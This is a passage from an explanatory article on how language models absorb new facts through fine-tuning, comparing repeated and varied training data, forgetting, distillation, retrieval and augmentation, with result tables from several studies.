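The researchers graded the answers both strictly, requiring the right conclusion, and leniently, also accepting answers that stated the fact without answering the question. For example, if a model were asked whether a zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, the reply "Zorvathine melts below −10 °C" would pass only the lenient test. The difference between the two scores roughly measures floating beliefs.

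After training on one fact, the difference was 26 to 28 percentage points with repeated training and only 3 to 4 with varied training. The pattern also held for a model with 8 billion weights and for full fine-tuning. Repeating the statement for eight times as many steps didn't consistently help the model apply it. But training on 24 different prompts that only asked the model to recall or restate the fact reduced the difference from 27.4 points to 5.4, so the model didn't need to see worked applications in training to apply the fact. This supports the view that varied wording makes a fact easier to access. It's better evidence for that view than Lampinen and colleagues' results, because their training text probably contained the tested conclusions.

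#### What happens to earlier facts

After training the model on all twenty facts, the researchers tested it on the first nineteen with questions that required recall, rewording, application and composition. They graded the answers strictly.

| Training method | Correct answers about earlier facts |
|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 1% |
| Distillation on the teacher's answers | 13% |
| Distillation on the student's answers (two versions) | 27% and 31% |
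| Varied examples | 46% |

In the two versions in the third row, the student wrote an answer and the teacher supplied its probabilities at each token. One version weighted the disagreements by the teacher's probabilities and the other by the student's. Both preserved more than distillation on answers the teacher had written in advance, but neither matched plain fine-tuning on varied examples. With a second set of invented facts, repeated training scored 2.9% and varied training scored 36.8%.

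An obvious explanation is that varied training stores each fact more securely. To test it, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten more, changing the kind of data for the first fact and for the later ones separately. These are the percentages of correct answers about the first fact:

| Training on the first fact | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 9.0% | 47.8% |
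| Varied | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The later training mattered, but how the model learned the first fact made almost no difference. A developer who wants to protect old facts should therefore vary the data used to teach new ones.

The forgotten facts hadn't entirely disappeared. In 54 cases after repeated training, the model got every question about a fact wrong. Yet in the median case, the sentence stating the fact had kept 69% of the log-probability it gained in training. Of the wrong answers about these facts, 68.8% contained content from a fact the model had learned later. The researchers suggest that the model had lost access to the facts, but they didn't show that the facts could be recovered.

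Training repeatedly on one sentence also changed the weights more than training on varied examples for the same number of steps. Larger changes tend to cause more forgetting, so the benefit of variety may come partly from smaller updates. O'Neill and colleagues tried making each update change the weights in different directions from earlier updates, but this produced no clear improvement.

Even varied training damaged the model's other abilities. After the model was trained on twenty facts, its average score on a small set of unrelated tests, mostly mathematics and general knowledge, fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. A system meant to follow the news would have to learn far more than twenty facts. The invented facts contradicted what the model already knew, though, so ordinary new facts may be less disruptive.

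### Putting the fact back in the prompt

O'Neill and colleagues also put the written facts back in the prompt of the model that had learned them through varied training. It then got 77.4% of application and composition questions right, compared with about 46% on the first nineteen without the facts in its prompt. This is an easy improvement for a developer who has the original text.

Retrieval-augmented generation does this automatically by searching a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and adding them to the prompt. In 2023, Ovadia and colleagues found that retrieval worked better than fine-tuning for giving models new knowledge. Their fine-tuning included training on paraphrases of Wikipedia articles, but Yang and colleagues note that this didn't consistently improve performance.

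Later comparisons are less one-sided. Deductive closure training beat the lookup method on MQuAKE, and EntiGraph gave about four-fifths of the improvement that came from having the documents. Yang and colleagues also found that the two approaches work well together, since retrieval gave better results with the model trained on EntiGraph's text than with the original Llama 3 8B.

Retrieval depends on finding the right passage. If a user asks where the architect of the Skerrin Point lighthouse grew up, a search for those words should find the document that names Vollmer as the architect. But the document about her childhood may mention neither the lighthouse nor architecture, so the software would need to search again using her name. The model also has to use the passage correctly, and the CL-bench results show that this is far from certain.

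A model can sometimes retrieve the relevant fact itself by writing it down before it answers, as Chaudhry and colleagues trained theirs to do. This method needs no external documents, but the model has to recall the fact from the question, so the method helps much less with isolated reversals.

#### Latent learning

In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) explain the value of retrieval with an idea from early experiments on rats. Latent learning means picking up information that is irrelevant to the present task but could be useful in a later one. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed in a maze, but when researchers later put them back hungry or thirsty, they went straight to the right place. Lampinen and colleagues argue that language models mostly fail to learn this way through training alone. For example, training on "Plato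 taught Aristotle" prepares a model to say whom Plato taught, while the answer to who taught Aristotle is latent in the same sentence.

In people and other animals, the hippocampus can store individual experiences and bring them back later. Retrieval could do something similar for a language model by putting the original document in the model's context, where the model can use it for a new purpose.

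To test this, the researchers trained small transformers from scratch with and without oracle retrieval, which always supplied at least one relevant document, usually among several irrelevant ones. In one test, the training data contained 20,000 facts and the reversals of all but 200 of them. The model with retrieval did very well on the 200 missing reversals, while the model without it scored close to zero, despite having seen the other 19,800.

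Another test used 4,096 invented codes, each matching 40 input symbols to output symbols. The training data included the full definition of each code and messages written in it, but for some codes, certain symbols never appeared in the messages. The model without retrieval could recite a definition from memory, and it could encode the missing symbols when the definition was in its prompt. But it failed almost completely when it had to encode them using only the definition stored in its weights. Retrieval again largely solved the problem.

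The models had to be trained to use their context, though. In the reversal experiment, an eighth of the training examples showed a fact and its reversal in the same document. When the researchers removed these examples, the model with retrieval got only about 12% of the missing reversals right. In a similar test with the codes, it got about 6% right. Supplying irrelevant documents didn't help much, so the benefit of retrieval didn't come just from having more text in the prompt.

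Retrieval helped less in more complicated settings. It helped only modestly on a version of the nonsense hierarchy, possibly because the documents contained few clear examples of how to use retrieved text. In simulated mazes, it made an agent better at reaching objects that had never been its goal in training, but the agent remained much worse at this than at reaching familiar goals.

These experiments show what a model could do if it always had the right document, but they don't test whether it could find that document. Augmentation requires no search when a question arrives, but the developer has to guess during training which conclusions people will need. Lampinen and colleagues expect retrieval and augmentation to complement each other.

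### What each method fixes

The methods differ in which failures they address, and most of them help only under certain conditions.

| Method | Rewording | Reversal | Combining facts | What it leaves unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on varied wordings | Yes | Only if some wordings reverse the fact | Helps the model combine a new fact with what it already knows | Earlier facts fade as the model learns more |
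| Local augmentation | Yes | Yes, if the added text includes the reversal | Not across documents | Conclusions that need a second source |
| Global augmentation and deductive closure training | Yes | Depends on the instructions | Yes, for conclusions written into the training data | Conclusions that nobody generated |
| EntiGraph | Yes | Can state a link in both orders | Links within a document | High cost for a small collection |
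| Context distillation | Yes, with suitable questions | Mixed results | Works best for mathematics and coding | Questions unlike those used in training |
| Retrieval | Yes | Yes, if the model can use its context well | Yes, if the search finds every fact | Failed searches, and the cost of a longer prompt every time |
| Reciting the fact first | Yes, if the model can recall it | Little help when there is no forward route | Yes, if the model can recall each fact | Facts that the question doesn't bring to mind |

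Writing out every conclusion becomes impractical as the chains of facts get longer. If each entity has ten facts that link it to other entities, the training text would need 10 single facts about Vollmer, 100 two-hop conclusions and 1,000 three-hop ones. A developer can cover the reversals by roughly doubling the training text, but would have to choose which longer chains to include. For the rest, the model needs the facts in its context, either retrieved by a search or written by the model itself.
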